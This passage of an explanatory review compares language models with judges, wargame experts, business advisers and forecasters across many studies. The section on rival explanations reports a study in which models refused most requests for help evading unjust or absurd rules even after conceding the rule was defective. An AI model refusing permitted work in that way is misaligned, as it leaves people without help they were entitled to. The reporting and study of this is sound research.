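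The claim that sympathy influences judges rests on the war crimes appeal, since the car accident case showed no such effect. Both experiments show that judges follow the law less closely than they claim to. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, review direct tests of this and call the effect of law "puzzlingly weak". If many departures from the law result from confusion or chance, they don't reflect an expert practice that a model could have learned from better text.

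None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy, but a model can imitate the effects of a judge's motive without being told what it was. Opinions describe the facts and state the outcome. If courts are more lenient toward remorseful defendants, remorse and leniency will tend to occur together across thousands of opinions, even if no judge admits to a connection. Posner and Saran accept that further training on opinions could teach a model such statistical associations. The associations may be weak, though, because judges choose which facts to include after they have decided.

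The realist account is also available in writing. Scholars have published for decades on how ideology affects Supreme Court justices' votes, and GPT-4o could predict how Fuller's realist judges would rule. Posner and Saran argue that the junior-high version of the law outweighs this more sophisticated understanding. If so, the mixture formula implies that a prompt asking for a realist should give the realists more weight, but such a prompt did not change GPT-4o's decisions at all. Either judges' real habits are missing from the training text, or something in later training fixed the answer.

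The damages cap provides some support for the official account, because objections to caps do appear in print. All 21 of GPT-4o's departures from the law avoided a cap, and in seven of them it gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason. One would expect this if models learn the biases people write down but not the ones they keep quiet about. However, GPT-5 did not show a tendency to avoid the cap, even though the objections were still in print.

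### Rival explanations

The models may follow rules because of their post-training. Posner and Saran raise this possibility, calling it a "rule-of-law guardrail". When they asked GPT to decide a case unethically, it produced a lecture before complying. In *Judge AI*, they write that their conclusion would not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers. That exception is hard to reconcile with their experiments, because chatbots such as GPT-4o have generally had this kind of training.

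Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found a similar tendency to follow rules outside the courtroom. They wrote requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without the authority to do so. Eighteen model configurations refused 75.4% of these requests. The models discussed why the rule was defective in most cases, but usually declined to help anyway. Similarly, when GPT-4o attempted realism, it could discuss reasons for departing from a rule but didn't act on them. The study tested no base models, so it can't show that post-training is the cause. Helping someone to break a rule is also different from deciding an appeal.

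Newer models may simply be better at legal reasoning. The experimenters asked for a legal decision and supplied the law needed to reach one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most advanced models tested, followed the law most consistently in the car accident case. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each followed it only half the time, which suggests that absorbing civics lessons isn't enough to make a model a formalist. This evidence doesn't separate the effects of better reasoning from those of post-training, because developers use reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, to build reasoning models. Running a base model and its finished chatbot on the same appeal would help separate them.

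The resemblance to students is weak evidence about where the models' behaviour came from. A student and a model may both follow a precedent only because they were given it and asked for a ruling. The war crimes experiment also had no group without legal training, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was closer to students than to the general public.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, compared models with the public because he wanted to use the models to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable. Like ordinary people, the models rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair. Their judgments were closer to consumers' than to elite legal professionals'. When judging carelessness, they gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits, the reverse of what textbooks teach. So a model that follows the official account when acting as a judge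 can still reproduce lay intuitions when the task requires them.

Irrelevant details about a defendant can also affect a model's verdict. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with various political views in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient toward defendants from a background like their own and harsher toward those from an opposite one. So a general inability to respond to such details does not explain why Horvat's remorse had no effect on GPT-4o's verdicts. The role of judge may lead the model to imitate text in which judges ignore these details, or post-training may discourage it from showing bias in that role, and the verdicts would be the same either way.

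### Whether the model is the better judge

Many readers of *Judge AI* concluded instead that GPT-4o was the better judge. It followed the law and ignored a defendant's personality, as judges are supposed to. It also never contradicted itself, whereas three of the 31 judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it.

The best precedent for this view is a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. New York judges may consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee, but many also consider the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model predicted flight better than the judges did, and using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

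Posner and Saran answer that GPT-4o decided like the law students, so if it was a better judge than the professionals, the students were too. They consider that conclusion absurd, and Posner asked the audience at his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran add that the bail law sets a single measurable goal, which few areas of law do. In other areas, judges who depart from a rule may prevent absurd results and preserve public confidence in the courts.

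A weakness in the argument from the students is that a formalist can accept that they did better on this one task, a written appeal on a single point of law, without wanting them to run a trial or assess a witness. Posner and Saran also concede that no objective standard exists for deciding whether GPT-4o or the judges ruled better.

The judges' wisdom is easier to defend in the damages cap case than in the war crimes appeal. Several courts have openly defended full compensation for a disfigured woman as a principle that applies to everybody. It is much harder to defend convicting Vuković and freeing Horvat for the same crime on the grounds that Horvat was more agreeable afterwards, and none of the judges tried to.

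Volokh (2019) proposed evaluating AI judges by the opinions they write. He argued that if a program regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, people should in principle accept it as a judge. Such a contest would reward skill at writing the official explanation of a decision, whether or not the program decides cases as good judges do.

### Research and drafting

When a lawyer needs a memo or a draft complaint, the text itself is the product, so imitating what lawyers write gets a model much further than it does in judging. Posner and Saran's reviews of earlier research include several comparisons with legally trained people, though few with practising lawyers:

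- Nyarko and colleagues (2025) found that law professors preferred a model's answers to students' questions about contract law over answers by other professors, according to Posner and Saran.
- Heddaya and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's summaries of Supreme Court opinions rivalled those of human experts in clarity, accuracy and style, as Posner and Saran report.
- Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave upper-level law students AI tools for tasks such as drafting letters and complaints. Their productivity rose by between about 30% and more than 100%.

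The most direct comparison with a practising lawyer is an anecdote. In July 2025, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had recently argued before the Supreme Court and asked it the justices' actual questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate before the Court. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, found many of the answers plausible but noted that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question.

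Models can also imitate the form of legal writing without the substance. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that the models of that time gave false or invented information in 58% to 88% of their answers to legal questions. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the number of court filings citing nonexistent cases was still growing in April 2026, and courts were punishing some of the people responsible.

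## Strategy: crisis wargames and business advice

Governments classify most of their crisis deliberations, and companies keep board meetings confidential. What the public can read about strategy is mostly theory, history, journalism and commentary, along with memoirs and press releases in which officials and executives give the official account of their own decisions. Practitioners' actual reasoning therefore probably makes up a smaller share of the text in strategy than in medicine or law.

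Even the famous exceptions, such as the recordings of the committee that advised President Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, are small. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that these recordings run to 43 hours and 260,000 words. A full transcript would equal about 1/45,000 of the politics text in the Common Crawl sample that Wettig and colleagues sorted.

Data on real crisis decisions is rare, so Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used a wargame, as many researchers do, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Players in a wargame act as the decision-makers in an invented crisis.

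### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In the game, a US carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, players advise the president how to respond and when the crew may use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the president has used the weapon, a misfire has caused Chinese casualties, and China either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo. The two moves offer 21 possible actions, designed so that none is the best.

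The experts had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government. A single model simulated a whole team, writing out a discussion between six players before choosing the team's actions.

GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 expert games and 80 simulated ones, a gap of 17 percentage points would not be significant in a simple test if half of the expert teams chose the action.

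The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

The results of this study were more mixed than Payne's summary, which says that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues scored each team's aggression by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they chose actions directly. Writing out a discussion first made them more aggressive, and so closer to the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions got longer.

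The discussions were poor because the simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed, and hardly responded to one another. Telling the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement did not help, and Lamparth and colleagues call the result a "farcical harmony". One possible reason is that published text contains many lists of policy options and few transcripts of officials arguing about them. Post-training that rewards an agreeable tone would have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to write better discussions, and GPT-4's were already better than GPT-3.5's.

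Changing the players' professional background, age or gender made no significant difference to any model's choices. Neither did describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. Background, age and gender may matter little once people work as a team, but that would not explain the result for pacifists and sociopaths.

If the models worked like the mixture formula, these descriptions should have moved weight toward different writers. Some cues do have that effect. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which seven models acted most aggressively when told to play the United States or the United Kingdom. Much has been written about what the United States does in a crisis, and hardly anything about what a pacifist on its National Security Council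 would recommend. That might explain why the country cue worked and the descriptions did not, but nobody seems to have tested it.

The wargame had no lay players, so it can't show whether the models were closer to experts than to students or newspaper columnists, who might have chosen many of the same actions.

### Nuclear crises with no human players

Payne had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

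The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted them from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who ranked the steps by which a crisis can turn into nuclear war. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not their ranking.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases a random accident built into the game turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war.

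Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". We can't tell whether they are more sanguine than people, because Payne reports no human group that played the same game. He instead compares the models with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders would have had to live with the consequences, unlike a general or a student playing this game.

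The rules also penalize backing down. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A concession widens that gap, so it always loses the player more territory that turn than returning to the starting positions would. It could help only by calming the opponent in later turns. The models saw the results of every earlier turn and could have learned this. Experts might also have refused to concede under these rules.

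The prompts pushed in the same direction. They described one leader as dramatic, ambitious and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios presented the aggressor's opportunity as one that might not come again. Payne answers that the models behaved very differently from one another under the same framing, so the framing can't have determined what they did. This is a good reply for the behaviour on which the models differed, but all three refused to concede, and the framing could still explain that.

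They did differ a lot on escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Payne suspects that post-training taught it to prefer restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this preference. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

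One of Payne's explanations for the frequent use of tactical weapons is that Cold War strategic literature often treats them as usable. Kahn and fellow theorist Thomas Schelling wrote at length about how to threaten and fight a nuclear war, but neither had to decide whether to start one. A prompt about two superpowers, with phrases such as "escalation control" and "action rung", is strong evidence that a text of this kind comes next. The models may therefore have been imitating the theorists, and a different prompt might have led them to imitate writers who regard any nuclear use as unthinkable. Payne also suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that they were simply calculating how to win.

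Payne also raises the possibility that the taboo on nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks and has never faced enough pressure to break. There have been too few crises to rule this out. If ten crises could have ended in nuclear war and none did, the risk per crisis could still have been as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Scholarship on escalation as a possible cause

Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for an earlier set of models. They had eight copies of a model run eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They calculated an escalation score by assigning −2 points to each de-escalatory action, 28 to each violent one and 60 to each nuclear one. All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario where nothing had yet happened. GPT-3.5's average score in that scenario rose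 from 10 to 26.

According to Rivera and colleagues, people in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious than language models. They suggest that scholars of international relations mostly study how countries escalate, and that models trained on this literature may have picked up a bias toward escalation. They say this idea still needs testing.

This is plausible because crises that end quietly attract fewer books than crises that lead to war. A model that learned from these books how crises usually unfold would expect war too often. But much of the same literature is written to help countries avoid war by explaining how they blunder into it, so a model could also learn caution.

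GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat occasionally did. This difference is hard to explain as imitation of scholarship, because all four models were probably trained on much of the same work.

Rivera and colleagues also compared the finished GPT-4 with a base model, GPT-4-Base, a comparison that the experiments on judges lacked. In the scenario without an initial conflict, 7.1% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, compared with none of GPT-4's. The base model once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Post-training evidently matters a great deal here, but it is less clear that the base model's choices reflect what people have written about war. Two of the 27 available actions were nuclear, so a program that picked at random would choose one of them 7.4% of the time, about as often as GPT-4-Base did.

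Elbaum and Panter repeated the game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and tried several simple ways to reduce escalation, running the game ten times for each one.

| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Model first considers how to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
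| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first considers ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering the temperature cut Mistral's violent actions by more than 80%, so its most probable actions were milder than its average ones. This counts against a simple version of the scholarship theory. If training on texts about escalation had made escalation the model's usual response, a lower temperature should have produced more of it.

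The summary of research did not increase escalation either, but this is a weak test because the summary had fewer than 50 words and came from a review for military planners that warns about misunderstandings between adversaries. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text would leave out the literature on escalation.

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than telling it what researchers have found. Evidently it could generate peaceful options but needed prompting to do so, as one would expect if those options appeared in its training text less often than the alternatives.

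However, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better strategy. The score measures only escalation, so a country that gave in to every demand would do very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so it can't show whether the prompt made Mistral more like a skilled diplomat or just more timid.

### Fashionable business advice

Pundits write far more about business strategy than about war, because consultants, professors and journalists all publish advice for managers. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested whether models repeat the fashions in this advice. They ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). Each question described a tension in a company and offered two ways to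 resolve it, such as using technology to replace workers versus augment them, or prioritizing long-term versus short-term growth.

The models usually chose the same answer, the one that sounds better in a modern management article. They favoured augmenting workers and thinking long term. In many cases they kept these preferences when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for an analysis of the pros and cons. Details about the company made little difference. Levina writes in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* that the models chose the same strategies "regardless of context".

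The researchers trace this to word associations in the training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. If so, the models learned from the people who write about companies. Executives who replace warehouse workers with robots are unlikely to publish essays recommending it.

Another fashion is recommending AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to recommend options in several fields repeatedly ranked AI first. It also tested salary estimates, which, unlike recommendations, can be compared with real figures. In one case, it changed only the job title.

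### When popular advice is wrong

Neither Rogelberg nor Levina mentions correct answers to the business questions or a group of executives who also answered them. The researchers expected a model's answers to vary if it used the details of each case, so they took the clustering as evidence that the models ignored those details.

Clustering can also have innocent causes. If augmenting workers is the right choice for 80% of companies and a question includes little information about the company, a good adviser will recommend it every time. A low temperature can also increase clustering, because the model then gives its most likely answer more often, even when other answers are nearly as likely.

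The insensitivity to context is more serious. If one company should automate and another should not, a model that gives both the same advice must be wrong about one of them, even if we don't know which. But this argument requires pairs of companies for which experts agree that the advice should differ, and changing a company's industry or size may not reverse the right choice.

Executives' answers might also cluster. Levina compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", but testing that analogy would require answers from MBAs, consultants and experienced executives. If the executives preferred the same options as the models, the models would be imitating practitioners and might still be wrong.

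Some studies do include practitioners. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) found that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared how well people and GPT-4 found past cases that resemble a current problem. GPT-4 found more of the valid analogies, but it also accepted more false ones than people did because it often relied on superficial similarities. This could also lead a model to give the same advice to two companies that look alike but have different needs.

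A few business decisions have a correct answer. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will want, and anything unsold is worthless. If each unit costs *c* and sells for *p*, the seller should keep ordering until the probability that demand is no higher than the order, *F*(*q*), reaches

$$F(q)=\frac{p-c}{p}$$

Suppose a bakery sells cakes for $10 and is equally likely to have any number of customers from 1 to 100. It should bake about 80 cakes if each costs $2 to make, and about 20 if each costs $8. People tend to stay too close to the average of 50, so they bake too few in the first case and too many in the second.

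Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) found in *Large Language Newsvendor* that language models consistently make the same mistake. The models also chased demand, adjusting their orders toward recent sales, significantly more than people do. The correct formula is in standard textbooks, so the error can't be explained by practitioners failing to write it down. Simple imitation of the average person also can't explain why the models were more biased than people, although a low temperature can exaggerate a tendency that most writers share.

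The models didn't reliably apply the newsvendor formula, even though it is well established and widely available. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues that models excel at strategic tasks to the extent that the tasks depend on this kind of knowledge. That view otherwise seems reasonable, but it fits poorly with this result. Liu and colleagues found that structured prompts with explicit rules helped.

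Sound strategic advice can also be of little use when many companies follow it. If ten competitors ask the same model where to expand and all move into the same market, none of them gains an advantage. A medical treatment, by contrast, works just as well when every doctor prescribes it.

### Companies that exist only in a simulation

Two benchmarks from 2026 give models a company to run and score the result. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in charge of moving money between the divisions of an invented company. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing each have private information and give conflicting advice, though a single model simulates their views and makes the decision. Fixed rules score each plan on whether it reconciles the advice, moves the right amount of money, takes past decisions into account and respects the company's constraints.

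Five fairly small or older models averaged between 64 and 74 points over 13 scenarios. Their most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 runs. The table shows how much of the company's resources each model moved in two scenarios. In the first, a promising division needs investment but the company is running short of cash. In the second, a division that had received more and more money loses 35% of its market.

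| Model | Short of cash: share moved | Score | Lost market: share moved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |
| Nemotron-9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |

These answers don't cluster. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron were cautious when cash was short and bold when the market collapsed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse. So models can respond strongly to a company's situation, at least when the prompt describes it in figures and the answer is an amount instead of a choice between two slogans. Each case was run only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

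The scores depend on what the designers consider good strategy. Their case for bold reallocation relies partly on a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 firms, in which companies that moved more than half of their capital spending between divisions over a decade created substantially more value. That may be good evidence, though successful firms may also find it easier to move money around. The analysis is also published business advice, so a model could score well by having learned what consultants recommend. The companies in the test are invented, so the scores can't be checked against real profits. No executives have taken the test, but Dai and colleagues suggest adding MBA students or practising executives as a comparison.

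The other benchmark does calculate the consequences of each decision. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation widely used to teach business strategy. The player runs a battery company for several periods and must balance profits from its existing products against investment in a new technology. According to the project's page, *BBB Benchmark*, the researchers masked all identifying terms so that models couldn't recall advice about the game. Dai and colleagues summarise this and similar work as showing that models can write coherent strategies but struggle to adapt and to respond to competitors.

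*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) objects that simulations test performance against known payoffs, whereas real strategists face outcomes that nobody knows yet. A simulation's designers decide in advance how much a new technology will pay off. A player who shares their theory of business has an advantage, and that theory is well represented in print. The same objection applies to Payne's crises, in which escalation won territory under the rules of the game.

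### What could count as expert judgment

Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that unless strategy scholars define good strategy precisely enough to test it, other disciplines will build thinner definitions into the tools that managers use. The escalation score is arguably an example of such a definition, because it would rank unconditional surrender above a successful defence.

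Real outcomes would be the most convincing standard, but they accumulate too slowly. If one adviser's recommendations succeeded 60% of the time and another's 50%, a study would need nearly 390 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten major decisions a year, that would take 39 years, and nuclear crises are much rarer than that. Even then, one adviser might have the better record only because the decisions were easier.

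Agreement with experts is quicker to measure, but when experts disagree, it rewards a model for always choosing the majority's answer. If 60% of experts would send more ships and 40% would not, two experts chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always sends the ships agrees with a random expert 60% of the time, so it scores higher than the average expert although it never expresses the minority's view. Comparing how often models and experts choose each action, as Lamparth and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

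Researchers can also compare which facts change experts' and models' decisions. In the Taiwan game, the experts' choices depended on whether China escalated, but not detectably on the new weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the training. This comparison doesn't require a correct answer, and a model that only repeats a popular recommendation would fail it. But it measures how closely a model resembles the experts, not how good their decisions are. The experts arguably should have been more reluctant to use an inaccurate weapon.

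Parts of a strategy are easier to check than the whole. A decision to send ships, for example, depends on a prediction of what the other side will do, and that prediction soon turns out right or wrong. The models in Payne's wargames had to predict their opponent's action every turn. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But their opponents were other language models, and real officials may be harder to predict.

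## Forecasting: pundits, crowds and models scored against events

Researchers have collected forecasts from political analysts, lawyers, clinicians and amateurs, then waited to see who was right. This tests both the experts and the models that might imitate them. If practitioners predict events no better than well-read amateurs, a model gains little accuracy by copying the practitioners' predictions.

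### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and perfect foresight scores 0.

Suppose seven of ten events happen. Someone who gave each event a 70% chance scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who gave each a 90% chance was right that the events were more likely than not, but gets a worse score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

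### Political experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it, or no change.

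In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that the experts he studied predicted barely better than random guessing and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but specialists predicted events in their own area only about as well as experts from other areas did. *Comment*, a response to later research on expert forecasts, notes Tetlock's suggestion that avid readers of the *New York Times* should be able to predict about as well as the experts.

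The experts journalists consulted most tended to be the least accurate. They often had one big theory and confidently applied it to everything. If this is still true, the published commentary that models learn from over-represents some of the worst forecasters.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *The Ombudsman*, tested whether experts can predict decisions. They collected 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by novices about eight real conflicts, including a takeover battle and a nurses' pay dispute. The participants read a disguised description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Experts were right 32% of the time and novices 29%, compared with 28% for guessing.

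Role-playing worked much better. Green and Armstrong (2011) report in *Role Thinking* that when groups of novices acted out the parties' roles and negotiated with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Working through a conflict apparently helped more than knowing how conflicts usually go.

Neither study is strong evidence about practitioners. Many of Tetlock's experts were closer to pundits, and Green and Armstrong's experts had only a short description of a conflict they weren't part of. A negotiator who has spent months with both sides might predict far better. Experts did relatively well in a tournament on long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that, on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, they were as accurate overall as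 people with proven forecasting records.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams predicted world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the simple average of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

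The project gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated their forecasts often. It then pushed the weighted average *p* toward 0 or 1 with a formula such as

$$p'=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. (Lowering a language model's temperature to 0.5 uses the same arithmetic.) Moving the average away from 50% makes sense when forecasters hedge because each has seen only part of the evidence. If they all say 70% after reading the same newspaper, the adjustment makes the crowd's forecast overconfident.

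The closest comparison with professionals used an internal prediction market where US intelligence analysts traded on the same questions as the project's forecasters. Goldstein and colleagues (2015) found that the project's best method of averaging forecasts had a Brier score about a third lower than the analysts' market, even though the analysts could read secret reports. But the two groups pooled their forecasts differently, so the gap may be due more to the project's formula than to its forecasters.

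### Predicting the Supreme Court

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al., 2004) compared 83 legal experts' predictions for cases from the Court's 2002 term with those of a statistical model. The model was based on 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices and used only six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It predicted 75% of 68 outcomes correctly, while the experts were right 59% of the time.

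The experts predicted individual justices' votes slightly better than the model, with 68% correct against 67%. The model did better on the justices in the middle, who decided the close cases. The Supreme Court, unlike ordinary appeals courts, overturns roughly two thirds of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting reversal would probably have beaten the experts too. Most of the experts were academics, and only 12 were appellate lawyers.

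A crowd has since done better than either. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 players of an online game. The best way of combining them was right in 80.8% of cases. Katz and colleagues tried more than 275,000 ways of building a crowd, which inflates the best score, but crowds built in a wide range of ways beat the rule of always predicting reversal.

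### Pooled diagnoses, and when crowds fail

Pooling also helps practitioners. Barnett and colleagues (2019) studied 1,572 cases that 2,069 doctors and medical students had diagnosed independently on an online platform. Individuals listed the right diagnosis among their top three 62.5% of the time, and combining nine people's lists raised this to 85.6%. Even pairs of non-specialists did better than individual specialists working in their own field, at 77.7% compared with 66.3%.

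An identity explains why averages do well. For any group of *n* forecasts with average *p̄*,

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If three people forecast an event at 50%, 70% and 90% and it happens, their squared errors average 0.117, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The crowd can't do worse than its members' average, but it can easily do worse than its best member, who scored 0.01 here.

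Crowds do best when members judge independently, make different mistakes and each know something relevant. If everyone's errors are equally large, neither too high nor too low on average, and correlated at 0.5 because people read the same news, the average of ten people's forecasts has 55% of one person's expected squared error, and the average of a thousand still has about 50%. Even less of the error cancels if everyone errs in the same direction. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

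Uninformed members can also make a crowd's forecasts less accurate. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 behind. Voting also fails when enough members share a misconception, such as the belief that antibiotics work against viruses.

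### A formula that beats the clinician it copies

An imitator can also improve on a single expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used judgments by 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic from 11 scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from the scores:

$$\text{rating}=b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_{11}x_{11}+e$$

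The weights *b* represent the psychologist's policy, and *e* is whatever the policy doesn't explain, such as the effect of fatigue. Although the formula was fitted without the true diagnoses, its predictions were usually more accurate than the ratings it was fitted to, because it applied the policy the same way every time.

If *e* is unrelated to the patient's condition and the formula correlates 0.35 with the diagnoses, a psychologist's ratings that correlate 0.8 with the formula will correlate only 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 with the diagnoses. Using the formula instead of the psychologist therefore raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35.

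Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several predictors on Goldberg's data:

| Predictor | Average correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The psychologists | 0.28 |
| Formulas copying the psychologists | 0.31 |
| Formula giving all scores equal weight | 0.34 |
| Formula fitted to the true diagnoses | 0.46 |

Copying the psychologists consistently gained 0.03, and learning from the diagnoses instead gained another 0.15. The copies kept every mistake in the psychologists' policies, which did worse than weighting the scores equally. A consistent copy of a doctor who used the race coefficient for kidney function would apply it to every Black patient. The formula also can't use anything outside its 11 scores, such as a remark the patient made on the way in.

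### Models, the public and superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison of language models with people. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions generated from records such as stock prices. The other half are "market" questions from platforms where people bet on or forecast events, such as whether fighting will break out between two countries. Superforecasters and members of the public answered one round in 2024.

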